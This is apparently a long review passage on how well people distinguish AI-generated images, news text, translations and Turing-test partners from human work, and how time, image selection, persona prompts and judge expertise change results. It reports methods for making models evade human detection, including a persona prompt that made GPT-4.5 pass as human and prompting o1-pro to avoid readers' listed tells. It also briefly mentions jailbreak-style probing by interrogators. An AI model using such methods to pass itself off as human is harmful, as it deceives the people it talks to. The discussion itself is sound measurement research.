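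The team labelled the 218 images that viewers had found hardest, to find out which faults take longest to see. The labels covered anatomical faults (such as malformed fingers), stylistic faults (such as waxy skin) and functional faults (such as a rucksack strap that merges into a jacket). At one second, viewers identified 59% of images with anatomical faults, 60% with stylistic faults and 55% with functional faults. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% for functional faults and by 11% for each of the others. If these are relative gains, accuracy for all three ends up near 65%. Functional faults may therefore take longer to find but be no harder to find when time is unlimited.

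Viewers may also miss functional faults because they spend their limited time checking anatomy. When they explained why they thought an image was fake, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned function. Yet the team had found functional faults in 59% of the labelled images, more than any other kind. The comments covered a wider range of images than the labels did, so the two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable.

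### Who chose the images

The team kept only AI images that did not look artificial at first glance. This made the set harder and probably exaggerated the benefit of longer viewing, because the team had discarded most of the images that anyone can recognise as AI-generated in a second, where extra time would not help.

In their analysis, Kamali and colleagues also excluded every image that viewers identified correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 AI images and four photographs. This was sensible because they wanted to study ambiguous cases, but it removed 15% of the AI images. If viewers identified those correctly about 95% of the time, including them would raise average accuracy on AI images from 76% to about 79%.

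To measure the effect of selection, the team reran the prompts for 39 of its chosen images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The chosen image was harder to identify than the average new one in 35 of the 39 cases. Selection lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. Viewing an image for twenty seconds instead of one raised accuracy by ten points, so picking the best of a dozen images can cancel out most or all of the benefit of longer viewing.

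Selection also had a much larger effect than the choice of generator. The team compared the three systems only on portraits, where accuracy ranged from 73% to 76%. With a gap that small, picking one system's images a little more carefully could easily reverse the ranking.

Two portrait tests with 2025 generators had such different results that either one alone would be a poor guide to how well people recognise AI portraits. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Adrien Pavão ran each Midjourney prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Viewers were right 54% of the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) instead gave ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 a real portrait, had each system write a prompt to recreate it, and used the resulting picture. Their 1,664 participants were right 85% of the time. Neither test had a time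 limit. The whole gap can't be attributed to Pavão's selection of images, because the generators also differed and Kim and Kim gave participants four practice pictures with feedback.

Researchers also select the clips they use in video studies. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened clips for realism, tested 58 of them on a hundred people, and used each clip's estimated difficulty to help choose the final 42. This is good practice for a study of overconfidence, which needs items of suitable difficulty. But it makes the resulting accuracy a poor measure of the generators, because the researchers' choice of clips partly determines it.

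### News articles read at the reader's own pace

Researchers have mostly let readers set their own pace. The best-known example is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Eight models of different sizes each wrote articles of about 200 words from the headlines of 25 news stories. A program selected the articles by length, so no one could pick the best. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one.

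Readers identified 76% of articles correctly with the smallest model and 52% with the largest, GPT-3, which is barely better than guessing. Accuracy fell unevenly as the models got larger, but the average time readers spent rose with model size. Readers were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model, which was included to check that they were paying attention.

Readers would probably have spent less time on the better models' articles if they had become careless, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the falling accuracy. The reading times are much weaker evidence of how long a reader needs. A reader who comes across an absurd sentence can stop there, while one who finds nothing reads to the end and perhaps goes back. Reading time therefore rises as the articles become harder to detect, but it only measures how long people read before they gave up or guessed. As the drift-diffusion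 model implies, this could be far less than the time they would have needed to reach 75% accuracy. Imposing time limits would have shown whether readers of GPT-3's articles did any better with two minutes than with thirty seconds.

The team also tried longer texts. They took 12 news stories, had GPT-3 write articles of about 500 words, and showed them in three stages at intervals of 30 seconds to encourage careful reading. Accuracy was again 52%, but the experiment was too small to show whether more text helps. If each word carried as much evidence as in the shorter texts, two and a half times as many words would raise d′ by a factor of about 1.6. Accuracy would then rise from 52% to 53%, which is well within the margin of error of 48% to 57%.

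Model size no longer affects how well readers detect machine-written news as it did in 2020. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts and found that readers couldn't reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of six models. Some of these had as few as 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Accuracy also fell after about 30 judgements, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. This decline makes it hard to measure a timed threshold for text, because a staircase like the one in *HYPE* needs far more than 30 answers from each judge.

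### Does extra time still help?

For newer generators, most of the evidence again comes from people who set their own pace, and the results seem at first to conflict. In Pavão's test, the advantage of slow answers appeared at around 15 seconds. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, also found that slower answers were more accurate. Participants who took longer than the median of 34 seconds correctly judged whether a machine had produced an item 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster answers. They were also better at judging whether the item was true (74.1% compared with 67.3%).

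Kim and Kim found that longer viewing times went with lower accuracy. On phones, people spent 3.2 seconds per portrait on those made by ChatGPT-4o and identified 80% of them, compared with 2.7 seconds and 88% for Imagen 3.

The two patterns are compatible, because how long people choose to look depends on both difficulty and patience. Kim and Kim compared easier pictures with harder ones, while the other two studies compared quick answers with slow ones. Neither pattern shows what would happen if the same person looked at the same picture for longer.

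Raw times also understate differences between generators. Judges took only 20% longer on the ChatGPT-4o portraits than on the Imagen 3 ones, but under the drift-diffusion formula they would need about 2.3 times as long to reach the same accuracy. This figure is rough because the formula assumes an unbiased judge and these accuracies cover only the AI portraits. *MIRROR* (2026), an image benchmark with 27 generators and 50 human judges, records the response time for every answer as a sign of mental effort. Combining these times with accuracy in the same way would make them more informative.

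In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 participants each face for 2.75 seconds and played each voice once, in clips of about the same average length. The AI faces came from Adobe Firefly, and a commercial tool from ElevenLabs had cloned the AI voices from real speakers. Participants judged 65% of faces correctly (d′ = 0.85) and 54% of voices (d′ = 0.20). Because the experiment used only one exposure time, it can't show how accuracy would change with a different one. Ivory and colleagues suggest that longer exposure may not help much, because participants beat chance despite the limit. But viewers in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues also beat chance at one second, and they still improved with more time.

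Their data on confidence are more useful. With faces, participants tended to be more confident when they were right. With voices, an analysis of each person's answers found that people were slightly less accurate when they were more confident. People who can't tell when their judgements are reliable have no sound basis for deciding when to stop listening, so self-chosen listening times would be a poor measure of how hard the voices were to judge. Longer recordings may not solve this. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Barrington and Farid in which people could not distinguish real voices from AI ones in 20-second recordings.

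Judges can spend more time on voice or video by replaying a clip or by watching a longer one. Replaying is like looking at a photograph for longer, because the material stays the same, whereas a longer clip adds new material in which the generator has more chances to make a mistake. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) and *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), which used Google's Veo 3.1, both kept every clip to five seconds. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people could replay each of 36 clips as often as they liked. None of these designs separates the effect of replaying from that of length. An experimenter would have to assign both at random to do so, with some judges watching a five-second clip four times and others watching twenty seconds of the same scene once.

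Extra time probably still helps when a generator leaves faults that viewers can find by inspection, and the benefit probably shrinks as those faults disappear. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on where people look, supports the second point. Across nine studies of authenticity and detection, the clearest pattern was that the task became harder as fewer visible anomalies remained. But the only large experiment with random viewing times used images from 2024, and later generators may no longer make some of the faults that its viewers needed twenty seconds to find.

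## Live conversation tests of different lengths

A picture or an article is the same for every judge, but in a live conversation the judge decides what to ask next. Extra time therefore brings new material, and how much it reveals depends on the judge's questions.

### Choosing between two witnesses

In the simplest live test, which has two parties, an interrogator talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a person. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran five-minute versions in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The interrogators could therefore tell the two apart slightly, with a d′ of about 0.34. The 54% figure looks like guessing on its own because they were generally inclined to answer "human".

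In a three-party test, as in Turing's original game, the interrogator faces a person and a machine together and must pick the person. A bias towards answering "human" or "AI" can't affect the result, because every verdict uses each label once. An interrogator might still favour the left-hand window, but that averages out if the witnesses swap sides at random. For this kind of choice, d′ is √2 · z(share correct). With a d′ of 0.34, interrogators would pick the person about 59% of the time, so GPT-4 would have won about 41% of its games instead of passing in 54%.

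### Five minutes and fifteen

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used the three-party design with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogators could talk for up to five minutes. Some of the language models were given only background information, such as recent news, and a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona prompt, which told them to answer as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, the 1960s program, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

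Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and a 15-minute limit, and interrogators could not end conversations early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

| How often interrogators chose the machine as the human | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
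| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% without it. With the prompt, interrogators were therefore right 27% of the time, for a d′ of about −0.87. The negative value means that they did distinguish GPT-4.5 from people but tended to swap the labels, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that in one sense this is a failure to be indistinguishable. They attribute it to GPT-4.5 fitting the interrogators' idea of a person better than most real people did. Interrogators received no feedback between rounds, so they had no chance to discover that their idea was wrong.

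The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the extra ten minutes, because these are different models. LLaMa, an open-weight model from Meta, was tested at both lengths with the same persona. Its overall score was 56% each time, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the five-minute figure combines undergraduates with Prolific participants, and only Prolific participants took the longer test. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as either of these about one time in ten. Since both rates fell, there is some evidence that longer conversations help interrogators, by perhaps nine or ten percentage points.

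ELIZA's result is close to what the theory of accumulating evidence predicts. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22, so d′ should rise by a factor of about 1.66 if each message carries the same evidence. It rose from 0.85 to 1.36, a factor of 1.6, although with only 73 and 95 games the close match may be luck. LLaMa's result doesn't fit the theory. At five minutes, interrogators picked the real person only 35% of the time, and more of the same misleading evidence should have lowered that to about 27%, but it rose to 44%. If that change is real, something in the later messages counted against the first impression.

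In a typical five-minute game, the interrogator and each witness exchanged only eight messages. They took turns, so the interrogator saw about four replies from each witness, none longer than 300 characters.

In games with a five-minute limit, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. Interrogators could stop early and had good reason to once they recognized ELIZA as a machine, so its short games were probably the easy ones. When everyone had to stay for 15 minutes, the number of messages exchanged had no effect on accuracy for any witness.

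### A test with no time limit

The strongest evidence for longer conversations seems to come from the untimed games of Temtsin and colleagues, in which 36 of 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5. Only 4 of the experiment's 74 games, which included those between a man and a woman, ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues say their results differ from earlier work by Jones and Bergen because their own games had no time limit.

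Temtsin and colleagues' prompt is at least as good an explanation. They told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", to seldom ask a question back and, oddly for formal language, to make frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's persona did nearly the opposite, and their interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other reason for a verdict. Temtsin and colleagues also brought people into supervised rooms on a New Zealand campus and had them practise on a dummy chatbot, whereas Jones and Bergen's participants took part online.

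The closest match in Jones and Bergen's data is the test in which undergraduates questioned GPT-4o without a persona. The undergraduates picked the real person 83% of the time in five minutes or less. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they did so 31% of the time. Using an older model and a plainer prompt therefore closes most of the gap between 31% and 97%, without any extra time to talk. Longer conversations may explain the remaining 14 points, but with samples of 54 and 37 games, chance could account for much of that difference.

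Temtsin and colleagues also tested whether longer games produced more correct verdicts and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the value of time, because only one interrogator was wrong about the computer, so there was almost no variation in that game for duration to explain.

Temtsin and colleagues recommend limiting future tests to 24 to 34 minutes, or 14 to 23 minutes if researchers compare the machine with chance instead of running a second game between people. They based these limits on how long their participants chose to talk, so the limits are useful for scheduling but don't measure how long anyone needed.

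### Reading a conversation somebody else had

Time is not all that matters in these tests, since people who read the transcript of a conversation can do worse than the person who had it. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test to 109 students, each of whom read 50. The original interrogators had judged 64.8% of these conversations correctly, while the readers were right 48.6% of the time. The readers judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of its transcripts, compared with 58% for real people.

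The interrogators came from social media and the readers from a psychology department, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. But Rathi and colleagues note that the readers recognised ELIZA and real people about as well as the interrogators had. The readers did worse specifically on the GPT models, where being able to ask a follow-up question should help most.

In terms of Wald's test, the evidence per message depends on the interrogator as well as the model. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games most often made small talk, which they did in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot abandon its instructions. These tactics were rare, and the people who used them may have been better interrogators. Even so, five minutes of small talk is a weaker test than five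 minutes of deliberate probing.

The readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, the reverse of what Rathi and colleagues expected. They suspect that the original interrogators ended a conversation early when something gave the witness away, leaving the long transcripts with the fewest clues. Readers may also lose concentration. That could explain a similar drop in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people tried to tell real group discussions on social media from generated ones. They did better as threads grew from very short to moderately long, but were close to chance again at 16 posts. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found no significant effect of length on verdicts about spoken dialogues. None of its speech systems came near to passing. Judges accepted the best one as human 38% of the time in English, while they accepted human speakers 87% of the time.

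*X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models imitated a particular person's chat messages and judges compared the result with a real conversation the person had had. The models passed much less often in longer conversations. GPT-4 passed 51.9% of the time after 3 turns, 38.9% after 10 and 13.3% after 110. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, fell from 51.8% after 3 turns to 7.1% after 110.

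In the 110-turn test, GPT-4 wrote the first 100 turns by itself, playing both sides, and then exchanged ten with a real person. The judges read only those ten, so they had no more evidence than in the 10-turn test. But the imitation had got worse, and one sign of this is that the models' messages had grown longer relative to those of the person they were copying. Wu and colleagues therefore show that models in 2024 drifted out of character when they had a long history of their own writing. Any such drift would also help a judge in a long live conversation, but the size of the effect could be quite different with a real partner or a current model.

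### Hours and days

The best-known plan for a much longer test comes from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wagered that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that none would. Under the rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews in a single trial.

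The computer passes if at least two of the three judges label it human and its median rank for humanness equals or beats that of at least two of the three people. The ranking is a sensible addition because a judge who labels all four candidates human still has to put them in order.

A chatbot called Eugene Goostman won the 2014 contest at the Royal Society by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, but this did not settle Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. The Daily Dot, a news site, explained that the contest's five-minute conversations and 30% pass mark fell well short of the bet's terms. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and the 525 people who answered gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time.

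A two-hour interview tests the computer far more thoroughly than a five-minute one, but three judges are very few. If each judge has a 70% chance of spotting the computer, it will still fool at least two of them in about one trial in five, although the ranking would stop it from passing in some of those. A session must include at least three trials. Three trials would take 72 hours of interviews and produce nine verdicts on the computer, whereas Jones and Bergen obtained 1,023 verdicts from about the same amount of conversation.

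No test from 2026 appears to have given interrogators hours or days to question a witness they knew might be a machine. Jones and Bergen mention tests of an hour or more as future work. The closest experiment is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which 22 volunteers texted two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They didn't know that one partner was a language model. A few became suspicious, but nearly all of those decided that they were talking to a person. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

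The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. That could explain why participants felt they had known all along, but not why they chose correctly. Guessing would produce 20 or more right answers out of 22 about once in 16,000 attempts, so the week's messages must have contained good evidence, which the participants had not put together because they had no reason to. The final question was in effect a three-party test after a week of contact, and 91% accuracy is far above the 41% and 44% that interrogators achieved against GPT-5 and LLaMa in 15 minutes. However, the models and prompts were different. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI partner, and may have identified it simply because it was always available to chat.

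### Minutes survived as a score

These tests could be summarised in a single number, the length of time a model can talk before people catch it. *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) developed a more rigorous version of this score. The researchers let chatbots talk to each other, mixed in conversations between people, and showed judges only the first few exchanges of each, up to five. If a judge had not spotted a bot after three exchanges, its detection time was known only to be at least three. Survival analysis, which doctors use for patients who outlive a trial, can handle such censored times. It gives a curve of the share of judges a bot still deceives at each length. The researchers had first let paid judges stop wherever they felt sure, but gave this up because the judges behaved too erratically.

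The method assumes that judges will eventually catch every bot, which was reasonable in 2020. But when interrogators pick GPT-5 over a real person after 15 minutes, its survival time is known only to be more than 15 minutes. The same is true of LLaMa, so the score can't rank the two. Survival statistics also treat being spotted as final, like a death, which doesn't fit the volunteers who suspected their partner during the week and then changed their minds.

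The persona prompt is a more serious problem, because a few lines of instructions can change the same model's estimated survival time from about 15 minutes to infinity. Without the persona, interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 about 64% of the time. If evidence kept arriving at the same rate, they would reach 75% accuracy after about 15 minutes. With the persona, the evidence pointed toward the wrong answer, so on the same assumption they would never reach 75%.

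Very different systems can also get similar scores. Interrogators chose GPT-4o without a persona as the human 21% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time, so they met the 75% criterion against both within five minutes, although only GPT-4o can write working software. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine a pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the persona into a model instead. *HAL* (2026) pursues that idea by extracting 32 traits of human-like conversation from Jones and Bergen's transcripts for use in training. Temtsin and colleagues are more critical, and compare the slangy young persona of an earlier test to Eugene Goostman, whose age and nationality excused his mistakes. The comparison has less force in a three-party test, where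 excusable mistakes aren't enough because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

They are right that the persona shows something a model can do, but the ability is narrow. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. In this study, people worked that out for them. Jones and Bergen picked their persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the 73% partly reflects their search for a good prompt, much as the choice of images affected the results of Kamali and colleagues. The best available prompt is the right one to test when judging the risk of impersonation, since a fraudster would look for it too. Comparing two models'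 capabilities would require an equally thorough search for each.

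## How results change with the judge's experience, training and expertise

How easily people detect the same model's output can depend on the persona prompt and on who is judging. Level of expertise, the only measure of discrimination effort that doesn't use time, relies on these differences between judges. If crowd workers can spot one system's work and only professionals can spot another's, the second system seems better. For this to rank models, each more expert group would have to notice everything that less expert groups notice, and the expertise needed to spot a given output would have to stay the same from year to year.

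### The dispute over parity in translation

The best-documented case is machine translation. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and used a slider to rate how accurately a translation conveyed the source sentence's meaning. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. Careless judges make this standard easier to meet, because random scores make real differences harder to detect.

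In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the same human and machine translations. When the translators judged meaning one sentence at a time, they chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a gap that chance could explain. When they judged whole articles, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. In one article about a new app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Judges can't notice this inconsistency if they see only a single sentence.

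Expertise alone did not overturn the claim that machine translation matched human translation in accuracy. The translators preferred the human version on accuracy only when they saw the whole article, and Läubli and colleagues left open whether crowd workers would have done as well with the same context. The translators also preferred the English of the human version, by 51% to 32%, even in single sentences, but Hassan and colleagues had asked their crowd workers only about accuracy.

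*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) compared how two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of the same 299 sentences. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations to Microsoft's machine translations. The researchers also preferred the human translations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five judges is a very small sample. The researchers counted as non-experts here, but earlier studies had called people like them experts. One of those studies found crowd workers' ratings "very similar" to the experts' ratings.

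*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, in which crowd workers and professional translators rated ten versions of each text, some human and some machine, on the same seven-point scale. The professionals ranked every human version above every machine version, both from English to German and from Chinese to English. The crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese seventh. Their average scores for the German versions ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide. Each sentence had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd, which may explain some of the difference in ranking but not the crowd's narrow range.

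Less expert raters can have different preferences from professionals, as well as noticing less. Professionals ranked one German translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, third, while crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers' preference for literal translations that are easy to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports the same tendency.

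Professional annotators have since stopped consistently ranking human translation first. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected results from the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose annotators mark and weigh individual errors, as Freitag and colleagues had recommended. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Some of the human translations were poor, and the share of segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87% across the human translations. Whether a system beats the human translation therefore depends on the translator as well as the judges.

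Human translators still had an advantage in novels. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers read long excerpts in both a published human translation and one by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They correctly guessed which was the machine's in 17 of 30 cases and preferred the human version in 19 (63%). They then compared short passages side by side and chose the human one in 522 of 772 cases (68%). Because the two rates are close, the preference became statistically clear more because of the larger number of comparisons than because of the closer reading.

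These readers knew good prose but didn't know how language models tend to write. Some took dashes as a sign of AI, or assumed that a machine wouldn't swear. They tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human.

### Readers who write with chatbots

Knowing the habits of AI writing can make a very large difference to how well people detect it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave five people 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the five people rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, a d′ of about 0.1 (0 is chance), yet rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. The fifth person, who edited AI-written text every day, was right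 about 58 of the 60.

Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. To qualify, a recruit had to judge at least four of five especially hard articles correctly and then at least 54 of the original 60. Four qualified and joined the fifth reader on a panel that judged 240 more articles. Across all 300 articles, the panel's majority vote was wrong once.

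The first 60 articles served as both the entrance test and the first experiment, so every panel member was bound to score well on them. The other 240 are a fair test of the panel, but the panel doesn't represent frequent users, because six of the ten recruits failed to qualify. One of the four weak readers also used chatbots daily, though not for writing, and the other three did some work with text. This suggests that neither frequent use nor skill with words is enough by itself, but four people are too few to establish this.

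The panel's individual accuracy, calculated here from hit and false-alarm rates, varied much more than its majority vote.

| Source of the AI articles | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 75% | 100% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 88% | 97% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
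| o1-pro | 95% | 90% | 58% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 83% | 88% | 48% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

For the last set, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the signs they looked for, then told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to avoid those signs. Average individual accuracy fell from 95% on the first set to 83% on the last. The vote stayed almost perfect because the readers relied on different clues and so made different mistakes. Reader 3 took slang and contractions as signs of human writing and judged every humanised article to be human. Reader 2 had never worked with Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses.

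Russell and colleagues sorted the explanations readers wrote for each verdict. Vocabulary appeared in 53% of them and sentence structure in 36%. The better readers recognized particular words as signs of AI, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the weak readers suspected any fancy word. One panel member noticed that invented experts tended to have the same names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. The weak readers wrongly thought people wrote more grammatically than machines.

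Panel members mentioned factual accuracy in only 7% of their explanations, so the panel's success is weak evidence of how well they would check facts. They worked through 8 to 12 articles an hour, including the time spent writing explanations.

### Brief training

A few minutes of instruction don't make people nearly this skilled. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether a human or a machine had written each of five short stories, news articles or recipes. The workers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% when it was GPT-3. The researchers then tried three kinds of training on new groups, who all judged GPT-3.

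| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts, with answers and explanations | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single kind of text. They raised the hit rate from about 36% to 50% and false alarms from about 35% to 39%, so d′ went from roughly zero to 0.3. Confidence rose faster than skill, with the share of "definitely" answers going from 50% to 65%. Workers also commented more on content and less on spelling and style. The untrained group had taken part in an earlier round, so workers were not randomly assigned to training or no training.

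Training has had a somewhat larger effect with faces. In *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, Hany Farid reports that 315 people classified faces with 48% accuracy. Another 219, who saw examples of common faults beforehand and learned after each face whether they were right, reached 59%. Because this group had both examples and feedback, the result doesn't show which one helped.

The texts in Clark and colleagues' experiment ended soon after 100 words, while Russell and colleagues' articles averaged 600 to 800 words. Length can't explain the panel's advantage, however, because the four weak readers judged the same articles and did little better than guessing.

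A more likely explanation is the amount of practice. People who prompt a chatbot and edit its answers know who wrote the text, so each working day gives them many correctly labelled examples, far more than three practice texts. But none of these experiments randomly assigned people to months of chatbot use, and the people who qualified for the panel may already have been unusually observant. A direct test would randomly assign ordinary readers to receive either several hundred labelled articles or none, then compare the two groups on new articles.

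### Agreement and repeatability

Even professional judges often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the 2018 translation experiment by Läubli and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. In the 2020 comparison, it was 0.25 for professionals and 0.13 for researchers. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) also reports that experts didn't agree strongly on which translation was better, although they tended to score the human ones higher.

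Low agreement between judges can mean that they are careless or that the items barely differ. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Clark and colleagues found that groups who agreed more were no more accurate, and most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made the same mistake of judging GPT-4.5 to be the human when it was given a persona.

Professionals also differ in strictness. Among the six who marked errors in Chinese–English translations for Freitag and colleagues, the strictest gave 79% more error points than the most lenient. That gap was larger than the one between the best machine translation and the best human one, where the machine translation had 47% more error points. A single professional's score for one translation would therefore mean little without that person's scores for others. The experiment could still compare translations because each professional judged all ten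 versions of the same documents, so a strict judge was strict with every version.

Freitag and colleagues also estimated that closely reproducing their full ranking would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, where the systems were closer in quality. Experts are scarce, so needing more ratings as the differences shrink makes it harder to use them. Presentation can also affect repeatability. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* reports that repeated runs of an evaluation agreed more closely when crowd workers judged audio than when they judged text alone.

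Expert and novice judges usually differ in pay and care as well as expertise. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for five texts and rejected the work of 19% of participants. Russell and colleagues paid $2 for each article, required a paragraph of explanation and allowed a week for each set of 60. Neither team varied pay separately, so these results can't show how well novices would do if they were paid more. Fatigue is also hard to separate from skill. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues think learning and fatigue probably both affected their judges, but they didn't measure either. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, readers of machine-written news became less accurate after about 30 judgements, half the number in each set that Russell and colleagues assigned.

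### How a model becomes easier to recognise

With experience, a human judge learns roughly what the ideal judge in Wald's test knows. Suppose 3% of human-written articles mention an Emily or a Sarah. For a reader who knows that 63% of GPT-4o's articles do, seeing either name multiplies the odds that GPT-4o wrote the article by about 20, while a reader who doesn't know this learns nothing from the name. The KL divergence is the same for both readers, but the experienced one has a much lower human slowdown factor.

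The same model can therefore become easier to recognise without changing. Its first readers can't know which phrases it will repeat, but a year later many people are tired of them. None of these experiments measured this effect directly, which would require showing the same old articles to new readers every year. Models could also become harder to recognise if people start to write like chatbots. The panel already mistook some human writing for AI output, often because the author had used a word like "delve" or several three-item lists in a row.

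What people learn about one model can also mislead them about the next. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, found that most of the models they examined used a less varied vocabulary than people do, but that GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 used a more varied one. A reader who had learned to associate repetitive wording with machines would tend to mistake text from these three models for human writing, and human writing for machine text.

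Bevendorff and colleagues argue that as models become more human-like, detecting them will increasingly resemble recognising an individual human author. This fits the panel's results well, since its members recognised ChatGPT much as an editor recognises a regular contributor. If readers who don't know a model's writing fail to recognise it, that is not evidence that the model writes well.

### Whether "only experts can tell" ranks models

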